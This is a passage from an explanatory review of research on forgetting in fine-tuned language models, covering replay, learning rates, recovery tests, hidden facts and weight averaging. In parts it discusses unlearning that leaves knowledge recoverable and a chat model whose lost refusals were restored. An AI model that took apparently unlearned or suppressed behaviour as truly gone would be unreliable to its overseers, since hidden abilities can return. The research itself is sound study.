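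Two theoretical papers support parts of this account. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that training on entirely correct examples can cause forgetting, because the model also learns arbitrary preferences of style, like the staff's preference for "Claim approved". *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a model with one old behaviour and one new one. Supervised training on the new behaviour alone drives the old one's share of the model's outputs to zero, but if a fraction λ of the examples show the old behaviour, its share settles at λ. Reinforcement learning barely disturbs the old behaviour. However, the analysis gives reinforcement learning a target that already includes the old behaviour, so its advantage is partly built into the setup.

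*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning in terms of the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised training minimizes KL(target‖model), so the model must assign probability to every reply in the dataset, which leaves less for other replies. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model‖target), which depends mainly on replies the model already gives. Lambert also describes an experiment that trained models to navigate streets with directions such as "north", then tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training cut it to 1.3%, apparently destroying a skill the original model had.

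### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Harmon and colleagues found no such difference between the two methods in released models. Their comparison was uncontrolled, so it doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues' result. Some developers, for example, may have chosen supervised data close to what the model would have written anyway. But the finding does mean that a model's training method is not enough to predict how much it forgot.

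Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests were too easy because the tasks resembled what the models had seen in pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, on five newer tasks in a row, including navigation and reading financial charts. Its average score on 11 other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with supervised training and to between 50.9 and 53.1 with three kinds of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, but the loss of 6 to 9 points was still substantial.

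They also argue that researchers should measure KL divergence on old tasks. If a model's outputs on history questions haven't changed, its history score can't have changed either, and they prove that a small divergence on those questions limits the loss. A small divergence on insurance claims doesn't guarantee this unless the claims resemble history questions. In their tests, adding the usual penalty for divergence on the new task consistently slowed learning without reliably improving final accuracy. The law in *RL's Razor* is useful because it needs no old data, but it is therefore best treated as a warning sign rather than a substitute for testing old abilities.

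During reinforcement learning, a model can forget solutions even within the task it is being trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that the model learns to solve some of them but later fails at them. Replaying the model's earlier successful attempts helps it keep a wider range of solutions.

An insurer that wants its model to learn from documents has no obvious reward to use. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) instead trains the model to match a frozen copy of itself. The copy is given the beginning of a document and assigns probabilities to the words of the next sentence. The model in training is given only that sentence and learns to match the copy's probabilities, so it has to store the information from the beginning. With Qwen2.5 7B,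 ordinary fine-tuning on documents lowered scores by nearly 15 points in following instructions and more than 25 in mathematics. With the new method, both losses stayed under 5 points and the model learned the documents better.

In these experiments, ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had improved most after pretraining, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the earlier gain and the later loss. Scores hardly changed on MMLU-Pro and other tests where training after pretraining had brought little improvement. This suggests that a narrowly fine-tuned model may keep what it read about AI in pretraining more easily than what chat training taught it about itself, though none of these tests measured either kind of knowledge.

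### Replay written by the model

Mixing in old data prevents much forgetting, but most people who fine-tune a model don't have its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that the model can write a substitute. They save a frozen copy of the original, have it generate text, and train with the loss

L = L_new + λL_replay

L_new is the ordinary next-token loss on the new task. L_replay measures how far the model's predictions on the generated text have moved from the frozen copy's, usually by KL divergence, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes this change. When the original model generated the text, using next-token loss for L_replay has the same effect on average, but KL divergence gives a less noisy signal because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens instead of using only the sampled one.

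One of their tests resembles the 1989 experiment with sums. A model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when it also trained on examples generated by its own earlier version.

They then pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Replay with KL divergence caused the least forgetting, and generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, which contradicts Biderman and colleagues' finding. But Marek and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every method, and adapters typically need a higher one. Their result shows that learning less doesn't guarantee forgetting less, but it doesn't show that adapters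 are generally worse.

In the most realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, an instruction-tuned model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that begins any document, and it produced passages like those in pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical article or an essay on Cinderella. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU and two tests of common sense and school science. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this average, and replay with KL divergence almost entirely prevented the drop.

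Public text from another model's pretraining collection worked equally well with KL divergence. With next-token loss, however, the same text made forgetting worse than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text, whereas KL divergence only trained it to keep its predictions the same.

### Running out of room

Replay can't prevent forgetting in a model that has no room left. A memory made of ten switches can record ten unrelated yes-or-no facts, but recording an eleventh requires changing a switch that already stands for something else. A language model's weights can likewise hold only a limited amount of information. If they are full, storing something new means losing old information or storing it less exactly.

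Marek and colleagues tested this with 6-million-parameter models trained on English and Spanish. They pretrained one on 20 tokens per parameter (about 120 million tokens) and another on 17,000 per parameter (about 100 billion), then fine-tuned both on Spanish with replay. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model lost some English with every improvement in Spanish, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two languages. In related tests, strong replay prevented small or heavily trained models from reaching the target level of Spanish.

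Most specialized fine-tuning adds much less than a language. Marek and colleagues cite a typical capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) traces the lower figure to experiments with invented facts and the upper part of the range to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), which estimated 3.6 bits by training GPT-style models on random data. At these rates, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 to 28 billion bits. If an insurer teaches it 100,000 new facts of 50 bits each, they need

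100,000 × 50 = 5 million bits

or less than 0.04% of the total.

How many bits a model stores per parameter depends on how it is trained. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels. Even at 0.8 bits, the insurer's facts would take up less than 0.1% of the model.

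More importantly, the sum compares the facts with the model's total capacity instead of its unused capacity, which Marek and colleagues didn't measure directly. If only 1% of the model were free, that would still be at least 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, or 28 times what the facts need, so 100,000 facts alone are unlikely to force a 7-billion-parameter model to forget much. But the model also learns the wording, layout and habits of reply in the training text. It could still forget a lot, because nothing in ordinary training steers new information towards unused capacity. The lightly trained English and Spanish models had plenty of unused capacity and still forgot severely when replay was weak.

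Heavily trained models may forget more partly because they are more sensitive to changes in their weights, not only because they lack capacity. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that longer pretraining increases this sensitivity, so a weight change of the same size does more damage. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) connects this to sharpness, meaning that the loss rises more steeply as the weights move. Limited capacity better explains why the small models couldn't learn Spanish under strong replay.

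### Small steps and adaptive steps

A lower learning rate usually reduces forgetting, but training takes longer. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their small models at different rates until all had reached the same loss on Spanish. At low rates, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed. Below a certain point, lower rates used more computation without reducing forgetting further. Replay allowed the models to learn quickly at a high rate without forgetting much.

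The safe range of learning rates varies by model. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) finds that the learning rate affects which abilities decline and by how much, and that some updates damage old abilities without improving the new one. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports a critical rate above which abilities collapse, even in a 14-billion-parameter model. Most of the loss was in tests that required the model to write something, such as code, so a model trained at too high a rate may appear to have lost more knowledge than it has.

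*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (May 2026) proposes changing the rate during training according to the current loss. When the loss is high, the model's predictions are far from the training examples, and an update can be large. The paper shows that, for small steps, the rise in loss on old tasks from one update is at most roughly proportional to

η√L

where η is the learning rate and L is the loss on the current batch of examples. To keep this limit steady, the method, called FINCH, sets η in proportion to 1/√L, using a running average of the loss and a maximum rate. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. Training therefore starts cautiously, when the examples are least familiar, and speeds up later.

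The researchers tested FINCH by teaching models facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows accuracy on questions about these invented authors and the change in general scores, in percentage points. The last column averages MMLU, two common-sense tests and one instruction-following test.

| Model | Training | New facts (%) | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 53.5 | 0 | 0 |
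| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 83.5 | −19.6 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Low learning rate | 65.8 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | FINCH | 83.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 52.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 83.3 | −3.6 | −9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Low learning rate | 69.5 | +0.9 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | FINCH | 84.3 | −2.6 | −1.2 |

FINCH prevented nearly all of the large MMLU loss that ordinary training caused in Qwen. For Llama, it helped mainly with following instructions, where ordinary training lowered the score by 21.7 points and FINCH did not lower it. Llama's MMLU losses were similar under both methods. Across both models and three kinds of training, the paper reports 93% less forgetting, but in this total, improvements on some tests offset declines on others.

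The η√L limit is only an upper bound, and the proof covers a simpler optimizer than the one in the experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning might also have come closer to FINCH with a better-chosen rate or longer training. The models trained at a low fixed rate for comparison learned far fewer of the new facts, but Marek and colleagues found that low rates need proportionally more steps, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that a well-chosen ordinary rate could produce similar gains with little or no forgetting.

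## Recovery from a few examples and the mechanism of hidden facts

Most of the experiments on learning rates and replay measured only shown knowledge, so some of the knowledge they counted as forgotten may still be reachable. This matters to anyone who relies on a specialized model lacking certain knowledge. If the claims model has only lost access to its knowledge of how AI companies test their models, a little retraining on something else might restore it.

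### How a recovery test works

In a recovery test, researchers split the old facts at random into two groups, retrain the fine-tuned model briefly on one group and then ask it about the other. The retraining never includes the tested answers and only has to restore what the facts have in common, such as the tendency to name a club, rather than a claims category, when asked about a band.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) explains how to judge whether unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, has worked. Deeb and Roger use the example of the World Health Organization, which was founded in 1948. If unlearning had removed that date, the weights would be the same, apart from random variation, as they would be if the founding year were 1949. Checking this directly would require pretraining a model again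 on an altered history, so they estimate it with a recovery test.

The test only works if the two groups of facts are independent, meaning that retraining on the first group must not raise accuracy on the second in a model that never knew either. The founding date of the WHO and the date of a film premiere meet this condition, but the dates of a war and its first battles don't, because knowing when the war began helps to date the battles. One of the datasets pairs invented names with random birth years, which makes the facts independent by design.

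To measure how much survived, Deeb and Roger give the original model the same retraining and divide:

recovery rate = accuracy of the altered model after retraining / accuracy of the original after retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every tested unlearning method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing inflates the rate. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the altered model scores 53%, the rate is 53/60, or 88%. Subtracting 25 points from each score to account for guessing lowers the rate to 28/35, or 80%.

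Deeb and Roger object that relearning time, the connectionists' measure, has no reliable baseline. If a model relearns a list of facts in 50 steps, it may have kept them, or such lists may just be easy to learn. A model that never knew the facts would provide a baseline, but such a model is hard to find for well-known real facts. An insurer could instead use questions that its base model also answered wrongly. If retraining on other facts raised accuracy on these questions too, some of the apparent recovery would be new learning or better test-taking. This check is imperfect because the base model may have stored some of the answers it got wrong. Calderon and colleagues found that models often store facts they can't ordinarily recall.

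Retraining can recover old facts even when the training data doesn't contain any of them. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), a model was made to unlearn a set of news articles and then trained on ordinary instructions and responses, which were unlikely to cover the same news. Its score on questions about the articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1. Its score on news it was supposed to keep rose only from 51.6 to 53.8, so a general improvement in answering questions doesn't explain the larger rise.

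### A hundred thousand invented people

Unlearning is meant to suppress knowledge, whereas an insurer's fine-tuning does so only by accident. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied a recovery test to ordinary fine-tuning. To know exactly which facts the model had seen, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work.

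A model with random initial weights first trained on short biographies of 100,000 people. It then learned to answer questions about people from that group, such as which university someone attended. Finally, it trained on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 people who were not in the earlier training data. Accuracy on questions about the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage, which ran for 62,500 steps.

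At checkpoints throughout training, the researchers took a copy of the model, fine-tuned it for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Recovered accuracy stayed near 100% during the collapse and was still 96% at the end. The model can't have got this score by guessing, because there were 200 possible birth cities, 300 universities and 263 employers. So of the roughly 89 percentage points that the model seemed to have forgotten, about 85 were hidden and only about 4 were gone. The retraining was brief only in relative terms, because it used questions about tens of thousands of people, but none of those questions revealed the tested answers.

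Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. Part of their evidence is that the first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question-answering stage had, while later steps changed them in very different directions, especially in the lowest layers. Too high a starting learning rate doesn't explain the collapse, which still happened at a tenth of the rate, but after about 1,000 steps instead of 200. When the model learned about only 20 or 200 new people at a time, it forgot little.

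The term "task alignment" names the missing ability but does little to explain it. Both stages used the same questions in the same format, so it isn't obvious what the model could no longer do.

Because the lowest layers seemed to matter most, the researchers tried freezing them while the model learned about the new people.

| Training on the new people | Accuracy on original people (%) |
|---|---|
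| Ordinary | 11.2 |
| With replay written by the model | 18.9 |
| Lowest 8 layers frozen | 39.7 |
| Lowest 7 layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2 |
| With 20% of the old questions | 76.9 |
| With 50% of the old questions | 80.6 |

Accuracy on the new people was above 99% in every row. Freezing raised accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44% without using any old data, but replaying real questions worked much better. If the frozen models still stored about as much as the ordinary one did, more than half of what they stored remained hidden.

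Replay data written by the model worked poorly here, although Marek and colleagues found that it almost eliminated forgetting. A model can write plausible general text without getting every detail right, but a question about an invented person is useful for replay only if the answer is correct. Fewer than a fifth of the generated questions and answers passed checks for format, repetition and accuracy.

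Freezing also helped some real models. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on mathematics, its average on five general benchmarks fell from 68.9 to 22.7. It scored 8.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. That is far below chance, so at least part of the drop came from how the model answered. At a quarter of the learning rate, the average fell only to 64.2, and with the lowest layer also frozen, it fell only to 66.1. The average for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 72.0 to 57.4 without freezing and to 64.0 with it. These scores alone don't show how much of the remaining loss was recoverable.

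The researchers also restored refusals in a Llama 2 chat model that had stopped refusing harmful requests. Training it on ten examples of refusals raised the share of these requests it refused from 0% to about 99%. Its original safety training was far longer than this, so much of the effect of that training had probably survived. But refusing is a single habit, which a capable model might learn from ten examples without any earlier safety training. Training a base model on the same ten examples would help distinguish between the two explanations.

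### A thin wrapper over old abilities

If old abilities survive fine-tuning, the training must add something that keeps the model from using them. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this addition a wrapper, a small change on top of an intact ability.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer (the kind of network used in language models) to count letters in strings. In some versions, it had far more training on *a* than on *b*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could therefore answer correctly by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one, which gives 5 for a string with four *a*'s and five *b*'s. Models with little earlier training on *b* did well on such strings but badly on strings without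 the pattern, as expected if they were using this shortcut.

Jain and colleagues then searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve counting *a*. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the old ability back and damaged the new one. The "add one" step apparently depended on very few neurons, and the underlying counting remained. The researchers got similar results in a transformer whose weights they had built directly from a counting program. Higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation too, so fine-tuning doesn't always leave the old ability intact.

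They also retrained the models to count *a* again. When the original training had included plenty of *b*'s, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. With almost no *b*'s, the case that best fits the wrapper idea, it took about 3,000 steps. A model that had first learned to count *b* and was now learning to count *a* took 4,500, so keeping the old ability shortened training by only about a third.

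A second experiment used small models that write children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then retrained them to include twists again. For comparison, they gave the same retraining to a model whose pretraining data contained no stories with twists. Most of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists fairly often before the retraining, but one fine-tuning method reduced twists to the comparison model's level.

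| Model | Before retraining (%) | 30 steps (%) | 300 steps (%) | 3,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| No twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The models that had once written twists relearned them sooner, but the comparison model had caught up by 3,000 steps, so a researcher who looked only at the last column might conclude that all three had known about twists from the start. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a very small sample of stories. The losses during retraining are firmer evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the models that had known about twists dropped to a loss that the comparison models never reached.

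Researchers agree less on where in a network such changes sit. Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in the later half of the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that unlearning barely altered activations in the first two thirds of the layers. But Zheng and colleagues locate the decisive changes in the lowest layers, and they got their best results without old data by freezing those layers.

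### Forgetting that reverses without old data

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately restored the old ability. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that old facts can also return while a model continues to train only on new ones. They too used invented biographies, but randomly split the possible answers to each question, such as the companies a person might work for, into two halves.

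| Set | People | Learned in | Answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | Pretraining | First half |
| B | 2,000 | Pretraining | Second half |
| B′ | 500 | Fine-tuning | Second half |
| C | 500 | Fine-tuning, in a separate run | Both halves |

An eight-layer transformer learned fact sets A and B perfectly and was then trained on either B′ or C, with no replay. Training on C made it forget both A and B slowly and steadily. Training on B′ barely affected recall of B at first, but recall of A collapsed before the model had learned most of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined.

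In the first version, which lacked some of a transformer's usual components, recall of A fell to 12%. Yet for 86% of the facts in A, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half, so most errors occurred because an answer from the new half ranked above the correct one.

A small example shows how this can happen. A language model gives each possible answer a score, and the answer's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose someone asks the claims model where Oasis played its first gig, and the possible answers are two clubs and two claims categories.

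| Answer | Original score | After a shared shift | After erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk (correct) | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Another club | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Water damage | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Theft | 4 | 10 | 4 |

At first the Boardwalk has a probability of about 93%. If fine-tuning on claims adds 6 to the score of every claims category, its probability drops to 9%, and the model answers "Water damage". But the Boardwalk still scores 3 points higher than the other club, and its probability in a choice between only the two clubs is 95% both before and after the shift. Subtracting 6 from the score of every claims category brings the Boardwalk back to about 93%. In the last column, the Boardwalk's score has fallen below the other club's, and adding a constant to the claims categories or subtracting one from them can't fix that.

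### How new facts push old ones aside

To explain the shared shift, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network, an associative memory that stores pairs of keys and answers. A key is a list of numbers that stands for a question about a particular person. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about different people's employers would share a lot, because only the name changes. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap between any two keys, k_b · kₐ, is close to α.

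The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. It then rescales the state to a fixed length (normalization) and uses a second matrix to turn the result into scores for the possible answers.

Suppose the network is now learning a set of n new facts. For each new fact b, let δ_b be the direction in which moving its hidden state would increase the loss fastest. Training changes W₁ to move the state the opposite way. The old facts pass through the same matrix, so their states move too, in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the new ones. The rate of change for an old fact a is

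ḣₐ = −(1/n) Σ (k_b · kₐ) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of δ_b over the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is, so all the old states move together, in the same direction and at the same speed.

How much this matters depends on whether the new answers all come from one half. If they all lie in the second half, as in B′, every correction pushes towards that half. The corrections also push towards particular answers within the half, but these pushes differ from fact to fact and largely cancel. The shared movement therefore works like the 6 points added to every claims category. If the new answers come from both halves, as in C, the old states still move together, but in the researchers' simulations this pushed them towards one half over the other only a tenth as much.

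The shared shift is also fast. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the average error affects every state with a weight of 0.5, while an individual fact's error affects its own state with a weight of 1/128, 64 times smaller. So the network learns which half the new answers belong to long before it learns which answer belongs to which person. At the low point in the simulations, it recalled 17% of the facts in A, although 93% of the correct answers still ranked first within their half.

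### Why normalization brings the old facts back

Normalization gives every hidden state the same length, so a larger shared shift shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. If the shared shift has length s and the individual part has length σ, the individual part's length after normalization is proportional to σ/√(s² + σ²). When the two are equally long, the individual part is 71% as long as it would be without the shift.

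Early in fine-tuning, this helps the network with the new facts. It has never seen the new people, so the individual parts of their states point confidently to wrong answers, and shrinking those parts reduces the loss. Later, when they point to the right answers, shrinking them does harm, so training starts to reduce the shift. The equation for its length is

ṡ = α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

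Here d is the number of dimensions. γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts.

The other factors are all positive, so the shift grows when σγ_sh − sγ_ind is positive and shrinks when it is negative. At the start γ_sh is positive, which starts the shift. γ_sh soon drops to about zero, because the shared direction can select the right half but not the right answer within it. At that point γ_ind is still negative, so −sγ_ind is positive and the shift keeps growing. Once the network has learned enough about the individual people, γ_ind becomes positive and the shift shrinks. The old states move back along with the new ones, so old facts return without any retraining on them. Without normalization, the γ_ind term disappears, and in the simulations the old facts never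 came back.

The recovery is incomplete because the force that reverses the shift fades as the network's errors on the new facts disappear, and because some of the bias towards the new answers remains in the second weight matrix. The erosion occurs because each old key also overlaps slightly, and more or less at random, with the individual part of each new key. These overlaps cause small movements that differ from one old fact to the next, and nothing reverses them. When the network got an old fact wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer from the most similar new fact as the answer from a new fact picked at random.

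The theory also helps explain why recovery tests work. When the researchers kept replaying 16 of the 128 facts in A, recall of the other 112 at the low point rose from 17% to 50%, because the replayed facts counteracted the shift they all shared. By the end of training, the benefit was much smaller, with recall at 62% with replay and 54% without it. Replaying some facts can make other hidden facts recallable again, but it does little for those that have eroded.

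### Tests in transformers and a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment in a transformer with all the usual components. Recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% and later eroded to 75%. For each type of question, the researchers calculated the average change in the scores since fine-tuning began and subtracted it from every old fact's scores. At the low point, this raised recall from 53% to 99%, so the collapse depended on a change that the old facts shared. The shared change left the old answers scoring only slightly above competing answers, and changes specific to each fact then dropped many of them below. These specific changes contributed more here than in the simpler transformer, but they didn't cause a collapse in either model without the shared change.

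In the simpler transformer, the low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but always after the model had learned 36–44% of the new facts. The recovery therefore depended on how many of the new facts the model had learned rather than on the number of steps. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, so some of the damage attributed to high rates may be reversible. With only 125 or 250 new people, the full transformer hardly collapsed, much like Zheng and colleagues' model when it learned about few people at a time.

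The researchers had arranged the data so that both transformers met the theory's conditions. For a harder test, they used OLMo 2 1B, an openly released language model with about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 real-world facts, such as which company makes a product, and the model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. One version then learned about 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, nationalities and languages. Another learned who makes 1,415 real products it hadn't known about. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

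The last column gives recall after the researchers removed the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix.

| New facts | Step | New facts recalled (%) | Old facts recalled (%) | Old facts, direction removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3 | 28 | 77 |
| Invented people | 400 | 90 | 38 | 70 |
| Real products | 80 | 46 | 73 | 88 |
| Real products | 400 | 100 | 55 | 79 |

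When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts fell sharply, partly recovered and then gradually declined, as in the smaller models. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old ones kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. Removing the strongest direction restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. This suggests that much of the steady decline also happened because knowledge was hidden, not lost.

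Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to what the new facts have in common. An invented name gives no clue to its owner's employer, so the shared shift stops helping once the model has found the right group of answers. The name of a car model suggests its carmaker, so the shift continues to help and training creates no pressure to reverse it.

Insurance claims are more like the products than the invented people, because a burst pipe suggests water damage. If the explanation is right, the insurer shouldn't expect further fine-tuning alone to bring back the Boardwalk, even if the model still stores it. But the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

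### How much may really be gone

Palit and colleagues suggest that a shift towards new answers may be one specific form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues described. This shift can't fully explain Zheng and colleagues' result, because they drew the answers for all their invented people from the same lists, so the new answers weren't concentrated in one group. Their setup is closer to training on C, which caused slow forgetting and no collapse. Something else that the questions shared must have hidden the original people's facts.

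The small models also had plenty of spare capacity, which makes overwriting less likely. The simpler transformer had to store about 24,000 old facts, each a choice among at most 111 answers, for a total of roughly 160,000 bits. Its eight attention layers contain about 8 million weights, which at 2 bits each could hold about a hundred times as much. Marek and colleagues note that some small commercial models are trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, over three times the 17,000 at which their own model could learn Spanish only by losing English. In a model that full, learning new facts could erase old ones, and no recovery test would bring them back.

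Invented facts are useful in these experiments because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Facts in general knowledge are more connected, so a model retrained on half of a history exam might answer more of the other half by learning about the period, recovering knowledge it had before fine-tuning, or getting used to the format. Comparing it with the original model after the same retraining accounts for some of these effects, but measuring how much the retraining taught would require a model that was never trained on the material. A failed recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the retraining may have been too short or too different from the lost material.

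None of these experiments tested what a model knows about AI or about itself, but Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning is less effective on facts from pretraining than on facts learned in later fine-tuning. If accidental forgetting works the same way, what a claims model learned about AI companies in pretraining should be easier to recover than what it learned about its own identity in chat training. If the insurer later trained the model on ordinary conversations so that customers could talk to it, that training might accidentally restore knowledge that earlier tests had failed to find, as happened with the news in the mean teacher experiment.

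## Interpolating and repairing weights

Recovery tests use more training to bring back old abilities. Researchers can also edit a fine-tuned model's weights directly, usually by moving them part of the way back towards the original. This often restores general abilities within minutes. But most of these edits need a copy of the original model, which makes it harder to tell whether the fine-tuned model had kept the abilities or regained them from the copy.

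### Averaging two models

The simplest edit is weight interpolation, the uniform averaging that Aissi and colleagues tried on a robot model:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_original + αθ_tuned

Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced the method for image models in 2022 under the name WiSE-FT. It requires no further training, so a developer can try several values of α and keep the best.

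To see why an average might be good at both jobs, suppose the loss on old tasks is lowest at the original weights and the loss on the new task is lowest at the tuned weights. Suppose also that both losses rise with the square of the distance from their lowest point, like two identical bowls. If the models are a distance D apart, the extra losses at θ(α) are

old tasks: cα²D²

new task: c(1 − α)²D²

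where c sets how steep the bowls are. Each model has an extra loss of cD² on the other's task. At the midpoint, the extra loss on each task is cD²/4, a quarter as much. If the tuned model's extra loss on old tasks is 0.8, the midpoint has an extra loss of only 0.2 on old and new tasks alike, which may be too little to change many answers.

This advantage depends on the distance between the models. If they were twice as far apart, the extra loss at the midpoint would be c(2D)²/4 = cD², the same as the tuned model's extra loss at the original distance D.

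Real loss surfaces also aren't bowl-shaped, so the straight line between two good models can pass through weights that work badly. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 2 multiply the input by 4, and so do weights of −2 and −2, but averaging the two pairs gives 0 and 0, which outputs 0 for any input. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so it seldom produces such opposite weights, but long training can move them far enough to cause similar problems.

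### Where averaging worked and where it didn't

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) report a clear success in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They took a model that matches pictures to text, fine-tuned it on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and tested it on 348 categories from another collection that were not in the training data.

| α | Trained birds (%) | Other birds (%) |
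|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 (tuned) | 91.1 | 71.6 |

The midpoint recovered nearly all of the 11 points lost on other birds. It scored slightly higher than the tuned model on the species used in training, perhaps because the best weights for the training photographs aren't quite the best for new photographs of the same species. These results come from a single training run of one model.

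Averaging worked less well for a navigation model. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach navigation to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. Its navigation accuracy rose from 3.5% to 78.7%, but its accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell from 82.5% to 71.3%. Averaged models with α at 0.4 or below scored under 20% on navigation. The best average, at α = 0.6, scored 71.5% on navigation, about 7 points below the fine-tuned model. Its counting accuracy was about 74%, which regained about 3 of the 11 points lost in fine-tuning.

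A model can be good at both skills. Kumar and colleagues trained another model with a penalty for changing its predictions on random strings of tokens, and it scored 87.0% on navigation and 79.6% on counting. But no weights on the straight line between the original and the tuned model were good for both. Interpolation probably worked better for the bird model because the original could already name 89% of the trained birds, so it had little to learn and half of the weight change was enough, whereas the original Qwen model could hardly navigate at all.

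Averaging gave mixed results on released language models. Harmon and colleagues averaged three 7-billion-parameter models with the models they came from, both along a straight line and along a curve. Adding even a little of the original model made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and the reasoning model OpenThinker3 much worse. An earlier reasoning model, OpenThinker, improved slightly overall but lost a moderate share of its previously correct answers. Harmon and colleagues hypothesize that these models had moved further from their originals than is usual in work on merging, which would fit the bowl picture. They also note that successful merges often combine eight or more models instead of two.

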